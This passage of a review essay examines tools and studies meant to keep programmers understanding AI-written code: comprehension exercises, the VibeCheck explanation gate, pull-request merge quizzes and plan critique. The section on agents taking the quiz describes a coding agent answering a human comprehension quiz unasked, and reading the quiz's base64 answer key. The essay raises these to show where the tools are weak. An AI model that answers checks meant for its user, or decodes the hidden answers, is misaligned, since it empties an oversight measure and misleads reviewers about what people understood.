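The students who had to work with the code also spent longer on the material. On average, the baseline took about 10 minutes, Lead-and-Reveal took 15, and the code puzzle and typing over the code each took more than 17. Students in the baseline group could move on as soon as they felt confident, and they might have learned as much if they had been made to study the code for another five minutes. However, extra time is probably not the whole explanation, because typing over the code took almost as long as the puzzle but led to a lower average score.

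Some students liked typing over the code because it made them notice details, but others found it repetitive, and one called it "extremely annoying". Several students who had to fix planted errors said the errors confused them. That group reported the most frustration, 73 on a standard workload questionnaire compared with 47 for the baseline, though this difference also did not meet the stricter threshold. In the code puzzle, the tool sometimes accepted only one order for lines that would have worked in either, which could take up students' time without teaching them about queues.

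Lead-and-Reveal had a related problem. Students who had a different solution in mind had to work out the AI's, and one complained of "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". For the cancellation list, a student might have planned to remove bookings that start too soon instead of collecting the rest. That could work, but the next question would still be about an empty list.

One result seems to favour not requiring an exercise. Students in the baseline group ran the finished code 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for those who had traced it and 0.3 times for those who had written it from pseudocode. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the last two groups ran it less because they had already seen it work. But if a required exercise replaces a check that people would have made anyway, it will help less than its designer might expect from the effort involved. Designers should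 therefore find out which checks people make voluntarily before they require an exercise.

### Knowing what one can do

Kazemitabaar and colleagues then improved two techniques and compared them with the baseline again. In Lead-and-Reveal, students now wrote short answers instead of choosing from a list, got more context before each question, and received comments on their mistakes. In Tracing, students answered questions about whole blocks of code, such as a loop, and then had to explain what the block was for. Tracing therefore now included the earlier technique of asking questions about visible code.

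This time, 42 students from the same course in another semester used all three versions, each for a different topic and in varying order. Then, without AI, they filled in missing lines in six programs.

| | Baseline | Lead-and-Reveal | Tracing with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time with the technique | 7 min 51 s | 14 min 17 s | 20 min 51 s |
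| Reported workload | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Correlation between confidence and score | .16 | .26 | .15 |

The scores did not differ significantly (p = .150), and Lead-and-Reveal, which came first in the earlier experiment, came last in this one. Using all three techniques may have reduced the differences, because a student who had just answered nine questions about a queue might have read the next piece of code more carefully without being asked to. Still, neither experiment showed that any of these techniques improves what people can do without AI.

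The benefit Kazemitabaar and colleagues report is in how well students judged their own ability. After each training task, students rated how confident they were that they could write, change or extend similar code without AI. If those ratings were accurate, they should correlate with the students' later scores. The correlation was significant for Lead-and-Reveal (p = .017) but not for the other two.

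Answering questions could plausibly improve self-assessment. Students scored only 58% on their answers in Lead-and-Reveal, so they had plenty of evidence of what they had not understood. They scored 76% in tracing, which could have left them more satisfied with themselves.

But a correlation of .26 is weak, since confidence accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Chance could easily produce the difference between .26 and .16 in a study of this size, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues report no test of it. The p-value also seems to have been calculated as if the 84 scores, two for each student, came from 84 people. With 42 people, the same correlation would have a p-value of about .10.

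A correlation measures whether more confident students did better, not whether students were overconfident. If everyone expected to score 20 points more than they did, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone was overconfident. To find out whether a technique makes people more realistic, researchers would have to ask them to predict their scores and compare the predictions with the results.

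Kazemitabaar and colleagues presented the paper at a 2025 conference on user interfaces. In the abstract, they call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, but it had only the highest average in one experiment and the highest of three weak correlations in the other. The evidence for Tracing is about as strong, since its average was better than the baseline's in both experiments, although it took the most time and felt like the most work.

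### From a function to an agent's change

Both experiments used students, algorithm exercises and a chatbot that produced one solution at a time. Professionals who work with agents differ in ways that could make the techniques more or less useful.

The size of the code is the most obvious obstacle. Lead-and-Reveal asked nearly nine questions about a single exercise. An agent's change to the booking site might contain forty functions, and nobody will uncover them line by line. An experienced programmer would also find many of those lines routine, and would gain nothing from saying that a list should start empty. A tool would have to ask about a few decisions that matter, such as where the server enforces the deadline, or about the agent's plan, which is much shorter than the code. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked about AI plans for writing tasks.

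An agent could pause to question the programmer before it edits a file, as a chatbot can hold back its answer while a student thinks. But people often start an agent so they can do something else while it works, and questions that come before the code would force them to stay. Questions they answer when they return, after the code is written and the tests have passed, fit this way of working better, though some of the generation effect is lost.

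More seriously, all seven techniques treat the AI's solution as correct. Kazemitabaar and colleagues made sure it was, but acknowledge that wrong code would be a particular problem for techniques that hide the solution. They suggest running tests first. That would not help with the cancellation list if the AI had missed the 48-hour rule for groups, since its tests would probably omit the rule too. Lead-and-Reveal would then ask how much notice a customer has to give, accept "24 hours" and explain why that was right. A programmer who remembered the rule for groups might conclude that she was mistaken.

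Buçinca and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the AI was sometimes wrong and people had to notice. Their forcing functions gave people a chance to form their own opinion but never told them whether it was correct. A coding tool could do the same by asking the programmer what the deadline should be before showing what the agent chose. If the two answers differ, she has a reason to check the terms, even if both are wrong.

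## Explanation gates and merge quizzes

A tool can also let the AI write the code first and question the programmer about it afterwards. An explanation gate blocks generated code until the programmer has explained it well enough in her own words. A merge quiz comes later, when a change is about to be merged into the main codebase, and usually consists of AI-written multiple-choice questions about the change. One explanation gate has been tested in a randomised experiment. Anyone can install a merge quiz, but most of what we know about these quizzes comes from their developers.

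### How VibeCheck blocks and grades

The gate is part of VibeCheck, a plugin for the Cursor code editor that Sankaranarayanan (2026) describes in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. VibeCheck disables Cursor's "Apply" button, which puts code from the AI chat sidebar into the open file. It also detects text that arrives faster than anyone types, and treats two or more lines at once, or at least 50 characters, as probably written by an AI. If someone tries to get around the disabled button by putting the code straight into the file, the plugin undoes the edit.

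This crude rule would probably stop a programmer who moves ten lines of her own code from one file to another, and miss generated code that she pastes in very short pieces.

When the plugin detects an insertion, it covers the editor with a box that prompts the person to explain the code's causal logic and how the code handles state updates. State is the data an app keeps while it runs, such as the list of courses a student has chosen. A second language model grades the typed answer. In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the explanations. Both are far behind the models in use in December 2026.

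The grader uses a scale from 1 to 5, adapted from one that teachers use to judge how well a student connects ideas. People score 1 if they only restate what the code does, 2 if they pick out one relevant part, and 3, the pass mark, if they explain how the parts work together and why. For a 4 or a 5, they also have to discuss unusual cases or limitations.

Suppose the code enrols a student on a course. An explanation scores 1 if it says only that clicking the button adds the course to the list, because anyone could see that on the screen. It scores 3 if it says that the app waits for the database to confirm the enrolment before changing the list, to keep the two consistent.

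After a low score, the grader asks two or three guiding questions without giving away the answer. The person can try again as often as needed. Unlike in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tool, the code stays out of the file until an attempt passes.

### Building an app and then repairing it

Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 novices in the United States, of whom 53 were undergraduates in computer science or related subjects and 25 had recently finished a coding bootcamp. They could write a loop in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the JavaScript library they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a web app in which students log in, choose courses and get a warning if two courses clash. A random third worked by hand with the official documentation, another third used the AI freely, and the rest used the same AI with the gate.

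The experimenter then switched off the AI for everyone, planted a bug in each participant's app, and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. In simplified form, the working code looked like this:

```javascript
const reply = await saveEnrolment(course);
if (reply.ok) { showCourse(course); } else { undo(course); }
```

The word `await` makes the program wait for the server's reply. If the server has saved the enrolment, the app shows the course, and otherwise it undoes the change. The planted bug removed both the wait and the undo:

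```javascript
const reply = saveEnrolment(course);
showCourse(course);
```

The app now shows the course even if the server hasn't saved it, so the course can vanish when the student reloads the page.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the app on 12 tests | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Requirements met | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time spent building | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
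| Part of that time spent on "active thinking" | 88.4 min | 18.5 min | 36.3 min |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

People with the gate built apps about as good as the unrestricted group's, and the small difference in test scores could easily be due to chance. They took 16 minutes longer, or about a third. The gate took a median of 14.2 minutes. The average participant met it between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts to get past it. In 62% of the rejected attempts, people had repeated their prompt or the names in the code without explaining any cause and effect.

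Most of the group disliked it at first, and 72% called it "annoying" or "an obstacle". One participant had been about to click "Apply" and move on, but said the box "made me realize I didn't actually know why the state was updating".

The repair rates are the main result. Sankaranarayanan reports a chi-square of 13.8 for the differences between the three groups, but the counts in the table give about 12.7. This matters little because differences this large would still arise by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. A bigger problem is that the test compares all three groups at once, so it doesn't show that the gate helped. Fisher's exact test on just the two AI groups gives a p-value of about .01. Their repair rates differ by 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of very roughly 12 to 60.

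### A gate that pointed at the bug

The gate always included a question about state updates, and the planted bug was a faulty state update. In the paper's example of an answer that scores 3, the student explains what `await` does in the enrolment code, and removing that `await` was part of the bug. The gated group had therefore practised answering almost exactly the question they faced in the repair task, with feedback whenever they got it wrong.

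Of the people in that group who fixed the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan takes this as a sign that the gate made people read and understand their code. They would probably have said the same if it had simply given them a hint. (Neither the 64% nor the earlier 72% matches a whole number of people in groups of 16 and 26, so perhaps not everybody answered the survey.)

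A second bug could have distinguished between the two explanations. The app also had to decide whether back-to-back classes clash, which has little to do with waiting for a server. If the gated group had been better at finding a fault there too, we could be more confident that they understood the app as a whole. A general-purpose gate would have to produce this wider understanding, because programmers seldom know in advance which part of their software will fail. A narrow gate might still be useful where a team knows which mistakes would do the most harm, such as those in refunds.

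The gated group also spent about twice as long as the unrestricted group on what the paper calls active thinking, which includes manual coding, reading code and answering the gate. They might have repaired the bug just as often if the editor had made them read the code for an extra 18 minutes without grading anything. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay could have contributed on its own. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiments had the same weakness. Adding a group that has to wait or reread the code for an equal time would fix it in both studies.

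The comparison with the manual group is harder to interpret. People with the gate repaired the bug almost as often as people who had typed everything themselves, but the manual group had a smaller program to search because they ran out of time with 42% of the requirements met. On the other hand, some of the manual group may have been repairing code that had never worked. Sankaranarayanan confirmed that everyone in the AI groups had a working enrolment function before the experimenter sabotaged it, but does not report the same for the manual group. The paper also doesn't explain how the manual group could score 65% on the tests after meeting 42% of the requirements.

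We also don't know how accurate the grader was. An expert in learning design helped calibrate it, but the paper does not report how often its scores agreed with a human's. For privacy, the plugin logged the length and score of each explanation but not the text, so the logs can't be used to check the scores.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) reports on a university course in which an AI questioned each student for 16 minutes about the code they had handed in. The scores were unrelated to the quality of that code but tracked how well the students were doing across their degree, which suggests that the AI was measuring something real. The paper does not yet compare the AI with human examiners. An explanation gate has to judge people from a few typed sentences, which is probably harder than judging them from a longer conversation.

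Random assignment makes it likely that the gate, with its hint, feedback and extra time, helped novices repair this kind of bug a few minutes later. The experiment didn't test whether the benefit would last a week, and it didn't include experienced programmers, who Sankaranarayanan thinks might find the gate only a nuisance. One proposed improvement is a gate that demands less as the programmer gets better.

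### Subtracting repairs from test scores

Sankaranarayanan uses "epistemic debt" for the gap between a system's complexity and its developer's understanding of it, a concept close to cognitive debt. The paper calculates each group's debt as its average test score minus its repair rate. The result is 69.3 points (92.4 − 23.1) for the unrestricted group, 27.6 for the gated group and −4.0 for the manual group.

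These numbers have no clear meaning, because they come from subtracting a share of people from a share of tests. If the planted bug had been so easy that 90% of the unrestricted group fixed it, their debt would have fallen to about 2 points without their understanding their apps any better. The debt also falls when people build worse software. The gate supposedly reduced it by 41.7 points, but 3.3 of those points come from the gated group's lower test scores. The repair rates alone are more informative.

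### Consultants and contractors

Six people in the unrestricted group fixed the bug even though they had no explanation gate. While building, they had sent the AI an average of 4.2 prompts asking for an explanation, compared with 0.4 among the 20 who failed. Sankaranarayanan uses these logs to describe two styles of working. Some people treat the AI as a contractor, giving it orders such as "Make the button blue" and rarely scrolling through the code before they apply it. Others treat it as a consultant and also ask about its choices, such as why it used a particular React feature.

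The difference in the number of questions is very large, but it comes from six people. As in the Trio experiment, participants chose their own style, and the paper describes no test of what they already knew about web programming. It also presents the consultant style as what the successful participants did, but does not report how many people worked that way and failed.

Other results are mixed. Sankaranarayanan cites the Trio experiment in support, but asking the agent for explanations didn't seem to help the students in Balepur and colleagues' study. The benefit probably depends on what people ask and whether they use the reply.

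A gate lets people go on giving the AI orders, but they then have to explain the code it returns. Some students impose such a rule on themselves. One participant in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) described rewriting the AI's code and making sure "I understood it before I used it".

### How a merge quiz works

VibeCheck interrupted people about every ten minutes while they worked, whereas a merge quiz comes at the pull request, when the agent has finished and someone already has to decide whether to merge the change.

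PR Quiz, which a developer called dkamm released in 2025, tests the reviewer. It is a GitHub Action, a script that GitHub runs after an event in a repository, in this case an approval. As dkamm explains in *PR Quiz*, the script sends the pull request to an OpenAI model, which writes multiple-choice questions about it. The script then starts a temporary web server and gives the reviewer a link to the quiz. If she doesn't pass, she can't merge the change.

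Commit Comprehension Gate (2026) tests the pull request's author instead. In *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, IslandBytes describes a script that sends the diff to Claude when someone opens a pull request. Claude writes three multiple-choice questions, the script posts them as a comment, and GitHub blocks the merge until the author answers all three correctly in a reply. If the author changes the code, Claude writes new questions. The quiz costs 5 to 10 cents for a typical pull request.

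| | PR Quiz | Commit Comprehension Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The reviewer who approves | The author |
| When | After the approval | When the pull request opens |
| Attempts | 3 by default | Unlimited |
| Time limit | 10 minutes by default | None mentioned |
| Smallest change that triggers a quiz | 100 lines by default | None mentioned |
| Where the questions appear | A temporary web page | A comment on the pull request |

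The 100-line threshold spares reviewers quizzes on minor changes such as spelling corrections, but length is a poor guide to importance. An agent might change the booking site's cancellation deadline from 24 hours to 48 by altering a single line, and PR Quiz would not quiz the reviewer on it. The tool sensibly skips files that other programs generate, since nobody is expected to read them.

Whom to quiz depends on what the team wants to know. Quizzing the reviewer checks whether she understood the code she approved. One commenter on the forum Hacker News, where dkamm presented the tool in *Show HN*, described a bug in code written by a colleague who had since been laid off. Both reviewers still worked there, but neither could explain what the code did. Quizzing the author makes sense if the author told the agent what to build and will have to maintain the result.

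IslandBytes's tool enforces this by accepting answers only from the account that opened the pull request. That works when programmers open pull requests themselves, but if a coding agent opens one under its own account, only the agent seems able to take the quiz.

Other tools differ mainly in when they give the quiz. With sphinx-ci (*The Sphinx that makes you understand your own code*), someone requests a quiz by typing a command on the pull request. If the quiz service is down, the merge goes ahead, so an outage can't delay an urgent fix. *Learn while you vibe code* advertises another VibeCheck, unrelated to Sankaranarayanan's plugin, that can require a quiz before code leaves the programmer's computer.

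All of these let the programmer look at the diff while she answers, so they give her little retrieval practice. They may still make her open a file she would otherwise have skipped.

### Passing by guessing

Suppose a quiz has three questions with four options each, and a programmer who hasn't read the change picks at random. The chance of getting all three right is

(1/4)³ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

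Retries can raise this a lot. If the same questions come back and the tool marks the wrong answers, she keeps any answer that was right and tries a new option for each of the others. After three attempts she has tried up to three of the four options for every question, so she has found each correct answer with a probability of 3/4. The chance of having passed by then is

(3/4)³ = 27/64, or about 42%.

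A fourth attempt would make it certain.

| After a failed attempt | Chance of passing within three tries by guessing |
|---|---|
| New questions | 4.6% |
| Same questions, no indication which answers were wrong | 4.7% |
| Same questions, wrong answers marked | 42% |
| As above, but she can rule out one silly option per question | 100% |

PR Quiz allows three attempts by default, so the 42% chance of passing by guessing would apply if it repeats the same questions and shows which answers were wrong. Commit Comprehension Gate keeps the same questions until the code changes and doesn't limit attempts. Even if it doesn't show which answers were wrong, someone could pass by trying all 64 combinations of answers.

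Allowing only one attempt would stop most guessers, but it would also stop many people who had read the code. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly passes a three-question quiz on the first try only 73% of the time. Asking new questions after each failure is better because it keeps guessers' odds low and lets careful readers try again, though it costs a few more cents and adds perhaps a minute's wait. VibeCheck's typed explanations make blind guessing almost useless, but the team has to trust a model's grading.

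### Trivial questions and wrong answers

A model can easily write questions that don't test understanding. If a question asks for a new function's name, a programmer can find it in the diff without learning what the function does. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions a model wrote for data science courses fell short of what the teachers wanted. Some were trivial or contained hints, and others had no correct option.

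Newer models do much better. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote 60 questions in which students trace what a piece of code does, and the people who checked them had to revise only four. Balepur and colleagues also found few errors in the questions they checked. But in both studies, the models had a known task and a clear purpose. A model writing a merge quiz has to find something worth asking about each new change.

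IslandBytes asks Claude for questions about the code's logic that people can't answer without reading the code. Such questions are hard to write. In one of sphinx-ci's sample questions, a change adds a website endpoint that doesn't check who is using it, and the programmer has to name the risk. Anyone who knows a little about security can answer that without opening the diff. The question is also odd for a quiz, because the model has detected what may well be a serious flaw. A reviewer would ask the programmer to fix it, but the quiz lets her merge the change once she has named the risk.

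Another sample question is better. It describes a change that lowers the default number of retries from three to zero and asks what happens to existing users. To answer properly, the programmer would need to find out who relies on the default. But sphinx-ci bases its questions only on the diff, so the model may have written the answer key without this information. dkamm similarly gave the model only the code changes and comments, and suggested that design documents and the rest of the repository would lead to better questions.

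The answer key can also be wrong. *grask*, a tool released in 2026 for people who use Claude Code, handles this more carefully than the merge quizzes do. After a coding session it usually asks nothing, and sometimes asks a single question that the programmer can skip. Before the tool keeps a question, a model judges each option true or false without seeing the key. The tool discards the question if the model marks several options true, or marks only one true and it isn't the one in the key. According to *grask*, this check removed 6% of 47 stored questions, including one whose keyed answer described a naming conflict that doesn't happen. The same model normally writes and checks the questions, so it may overlook some of its own errors.

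If merge quizzes had faulty questions at that rate, about one in six three-question quizzes would contain at least one. If passing requires full marks, a programmer who understands the code would have to give an answer she knows is wrong, and a less confident programmer might believe that answer. Users of *grask* can type a command to reject a question based on a misreading of the code. Neither dkamm nor IslandBytes describes anything similar, though an author facing Commit Comprehension Gate could get new questions by making a small edit.

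Quizzes could also show where the answer comes from. A developer at Mergify, a company that makes tools for merging code, uses a Claude Code instruction file for a quiz on the company's codebase each morning. When the developer gave the wrong answer about which pull requests a scheduled freeze would hold back, the tool pointed to the line in an existing test that showed the mistake. A programmer can check such an answer without relying on the model's understanding of the code. A tool could also compute the answers. One commenter on dkamm's post had worked on an editor that asked developers about their code and checked their replies with program analysis, which works out what code does by exact rules. Program analysis is better suited to questions about a variable's value than to questions about the reason for a deadline.

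*grask* is also meant to ask about ideas that are useful beyond the current file, such as why many programs should not all retry at the same moment after a failure. Such questions serve skill formation more than comprehension. They would be a poor test of whether someone has read a change, because an experienced programmer could answer them without looking at the agent's work.

### Agents that take the quiz

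The most popular objection on Hacker News was that people would have an AI answer the questions. One commenter predicted that somebody would release a tool for this within a week. As of December 2026, programmers don't need a special tool, because the agent that wrote the change can also read and answer the quiz. An agent told to get a pull request merged might answer it without asking the programmer, since an unanswered quiz looks much like any other check blocking the merge.

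Commit Comprehension Gate accepts replies only from the author's account, and IslandBytes argues that bots therefore can't pass it. But an agent often works through its user's account. The tool also stores the answer key in the same comment as the questions, in a part that GitHub doesn't display, so it needs no database and the script can mark answers by simple comparison. The key is in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, so an agent that fetches the comment's raw text receives the answers along with the questions.

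Explanation gates have the same weakness. Sankaranarayanan's participants had Claude in the sidebar when they had to submit an explanation to GPT-4o, and the paper describes nothing to stop them from copying one across. It describes a guard against pasting only for the group without AI. Copying may do less harm here than in a quiz, because someone who rewrites an AI's explanation in her own words has at least read it. One participant kept submitting explanations with almost no content. Enough of them evidently passed for the participant to build an app that scored 82%, but he or she then failed to repair the bug.

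A commenter pointed out that a programmer could also submit a pull request that deletes the quiz script, and that a team in the habit of approving everything might not notice. Another suggested requiring a human to review any change to such scripts. A third thought it would be mad to insist on a proper review for the scripts but not for the code that customers use.

How much people cheat will depend on what happens when they fail. One commenter would consider firing developers who often failed quizzes about their own changes, and dkamm expected companies to want to track reviewers' scores. Programmers who are worried about their jobs have a strong reason to let an agent answer, and their manager would then learn little from the scores. *grask* shows no percentage, partly so that people don't start worrying about keeping a number up. People have less reason to cheat on a quiz that nobody else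 sees, but a team can't use it to decide whether a change is safe to merge.

Some objections were more practical. PR Quiz sends code to OpenAI, and one commenter was appalled that dkamm presented this as a privacy feature. Teams whose agents already send their code to a model provider lose little more privacy by adding a quiz that uses the same provider. Other commenters asked what a reviewer should do when the model misunderstands unusual code, or doubted that a quiz could replace imagining how they would have solved the problem themselves. A few said they would find PR Quiz useful, even for code people wrote by hand.

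### No trial with working developers

Nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of merge quizzes with working developers. The makers' pages describe how the tools work and why someone might want them, but include no figures on bugs, comprehension or time. The Mergify developer learned something from one question, which is encouraging but only an anecdote. *grask* does not yet let users vote on whether a question was worth asking.

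Practitioners suggest other untested formats. In articles that Tavantzis and colleagues collected, some recommend that a team review its understanding of AI-heavy changes once per sprint (typically a week or two). This would interrupt people less often than a quiz at every merge, but it would come after the code has gone live, when a misunderstanding may already have affected customers.

A trial would not be very difficult to run. A company could randomly assign its larger pull requests to a quiz, to a delay of the same length with the diff on screen, or to the usual process. A month later, researchers could ask the people responsible to explain the code and to repair a fault that the quiz had not covered, with and without an agent. They would also have to record whether a person or an agent had answered the quiz questions.

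## Critiquing the agent's work and annotating plans and diffs

Critique involves looking for ways the agent's change could be wrong, whereas a merge quiz only checks whether the programmer can follow it. The programmer can do the criticising, for example by naming a way the change could fail or comparing it with an alternative. The system can also criticise its own work and leave the programmer to decide whether the objection matters. In annotation, the programmer comments on a particular step of a plan or line of a diff, and the agent acts on the comment.

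The students in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study critiqued code when they repaired planted errors. Unlike someone reviewing an agent's work, they knew there were errors to find.

### Questioning the plan

An agent's plan is a natural place to start critiquing its work, because a mistake in the plan will affect everything that follows. Ghosh and colleagues tested two ways of making people question AI-written plans, though the tasks involved writing rather than coding. The 214 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, each completed five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article.

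For each task, participants saw a plan of four or six steps and a draft that followed it, both prepared in advance with GPT-4o. In three tasks, the plan had a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps, and the error carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, did the exercise for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

| Group | Exercise | People |
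|---|---|---|
| None | Click "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Pick a step, then choose or write down what the AI had assumed | 45 |
| WhatIf | Pick the most critical step, then consider what would happen if it changed or failed | 50 |
| Both | Assumptions, followed by WhatIf | 59 |

In the Assumptions exercise for the cancel button, the programmer might have to identify what the agent assumed when it planned to refuse cancellations less than 24 hours before the start. One option might be that all customers have the same deadline.

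The researchers counted people as over-relying if their feedback accepted a flawed plan or draft. Over-reliance was least common in the Assumptions group and most common in the WhatIf group, a significant difference (p = .008). But none of the exercise groups, including the one that did both exercises, differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that Assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but their main comparisons show only that it did better than WhatIf. The researchers also treated each person's answers to different tasks as independent in those comparisons, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

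A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. The odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with Assumptions as with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). However, this analysis also reverses other results. It shows higher accuracy on the tasks that contained errors, whereas the raw figures show lower accuracy. The researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round, in which case the second analysis favours Assumptions, even over no exercise. Confirming this would require checking the data.

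The exercises did not significantly change how hard the work felt overall (p = .39). People rated Assumptions alone as less mentally demanding than both exercises together. They found the combination the most helpful, even though it didn't lead to better judgements. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings were a poor guide to what worked.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the advantage of Assumptions over WhatIf to spotting an assumption being easier than imagining the consequences of a failure. The Assumptions exercise may also have had an advantage because it gave people more help. GPT-4o wrote a likely assumption and a wrong alternative for every step, while the WhatIf questions came from a fixed template. Somebody who reads "all customers have the same deadline", for example, has a strong hint about where to look.

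The comparison with no exercise may also understate how much such questions help. All participants had to write feedback on the plan and draft, and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so even those who clicked "Proceed" were already critiquing the work. The questions might help more when a programmer would otherwise approve a plan unread.

WhatIf questions may suit code better than essays. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the questions could help programmers check unusual cases at a later stage. Programmers can also test the answers, for instance by making a booking and trying to cancel it 23 hours ahead, whereas writers can only imagine how a different essay would have turned out.

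### Objections from the system

Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, argues that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" that questions people's work instead of completing it, for example by pointing out a weak argument or asking whether the task is worth doing. Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher who also worked on the plan experiment, cites earlier research by Salomon in which software showed students critical questions as they read. The students' reading comprehension improved, and the effect lasted. Sarkar warns that constant criticism would frustrate people, and leaves open how often a system should object.

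In that proposal the AI criticises the person's work. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the AI's own suggestions in *It makes you think*. They had 24 people draw up shortlists from a dataset, a task similar to choosing which job applicants to interview. The AI proposed factors for ranking the options. Some participants saw only the factors, while others also saw a critique of up to two sentences beside each one, warning of a limitation, risk or bias. The paper calls these critiques provocations.

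They found that provocations could prompt people to think critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. How people experienced the provocations depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much expertise and responsibility for the result they had, and whether the critique suggested anything they could do. The researchers mainly wanted to understand this experience, so the study is weak evidence on whether provocations lead to better decisions.

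The finding about what people can do is useful for coding tools. A provocation beside an agent's plan is more useful when only a person can settle the question, such as whether the centre wants to give credit to customers who cancel too late. The agent could also write that the 24-hour deadline may not apply to everyone, but if the terms are in the repository, it could reread them and correct the plan itself.

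Bad objections can do harm too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer described AI review comments that looked plausible but made no sense. The developer said people changed their code to satisfy these comments and introduced new problems.

### Seeing the AI's review first

On many teams, an AI reviewer already critiques pull requests before a person reads them. Its comments could make that person think harder about the code or lead them to skip parts of it.

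Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared the two possibilities in an experiment with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted problems in the programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. Developers reviewed one program unaided, another after receiving a review by GPT-4, and a third after receiving a review that named every planted problem. They believed that an AI had produced this complete review as well, although the researchers had written it and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it. (Some developers did only one or two of the three.)

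| | No AI review | GPT-4's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Median time | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence in own review, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them added very few. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and focused mostly on the lines it had flagged. Their reviews were longer, but the extra issues were mostly minor. In one program, GPT-4 missed that the code converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

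The developers also saved no time, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. The 95% interval implied by the researchers' regression runs from about half the odds of finding a planted problem to about double, so the study can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

GPT-4 is far behind the models in use in December 2026. The results for the complete review suggest that a much better AI reviewer would help people report more problems, but it would not necessarily make them better at finding problems themselves. The complete review listed every problem the researchers had planted, so developers could do well by keeping its comments. When an AI reviewer misses something, such as the clause about groups, the team depends on someone who has looked beyond what the AI flagged.

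Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. Buçinca and colleagues' participants similarly chose an answer before seeing the AI's. The precaution is sensible, but Tufano and colleagues' experiment did not test it, and it would not save time. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a paper on AI reviewers, still cited a controlled study with these findings as a warning.

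Developers' impressions are more favourable. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, mostly software engineers, in July and August 2026. Among those asked about AI review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Models had improved a great deal since Tufano and colleagues' experiment, which may explain the difference, but people can also misjudge their own speed. More than half (54%) said that the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient because they had relied on AI. People who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests, though this may be because busy reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

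### From a comment on the plan to a corrected diff

Suppose the programmer has asked for the cancel button, and the agent pauses with this plan:

```text
1. Add a cancel button to the customer's booking page.
2. Refuse cancellations less than 24 hours before the start.
3. Refund the payment.
4. Write tests for steps 2 and 3.
```

She remembers the clause about groups and attaches a comment to step 2: "48 hours for groups." The agent changes the step to "Refuse cancellations less than 24 hours before the start, or 48 hours for groups." She approves the plan. The agent writes the code, and the diff includes these lines, with times in hours:

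```diff
+ limit = 48 if booking.players > 1 else 24
+ if booking.start - now < limit:
+     return "Too late to cancel"
+ refund(booking.list_price)
```

The first line treats any booking for more than one person as a group, so two friends who book a tennis court would have to give two days' notice to cancel. The centre's terms define a group as eight or more people. She selects the line and writes "A group is 8 or more." The agent replaces `> 1` with `>= 8`, corrects the tests and shows her the new diff.

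Her two comments gave the agent information it had missed or misread. Attaching a comment to a line also saves her from describing where the problem is and makes a misunderstanding less likely.

But the last line is also wrong. It refunds the list price, so members who booked at a discount get back more than they paid. The programmer's comments show that she paid attention to step 2 and the first line of the diff, but they don't show whether she read the refund line. She may have checked it and seen nothing wrong, or she may have stopped reading after fixing the deadline. Someone who later sees her two careful comments on the pull request could easily conclude that she reviewed the whole change.

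She may not have fully read even the line she commented on. She could have written "A group is 8 or more" after noticing only the word `players`, and left the agent to work out the correction. To show that she understood the correction, she would have to predict what the corrected code does, for example when a group of eight cancels 30 hours ahead.

Current tools let programmers intervene in this way at several points. Cline, the agent in the study by Catalan and colleagues, has a plan mode, where the user can discuss the approach and answer the agent's questions, and an act mode, where it writes and runs the code. On GitHub, people can mention an agent in a comment on its pull request and tell it what to change. One manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed has the team write a plan that explains the design and keep it with the code for reviewers to consult.

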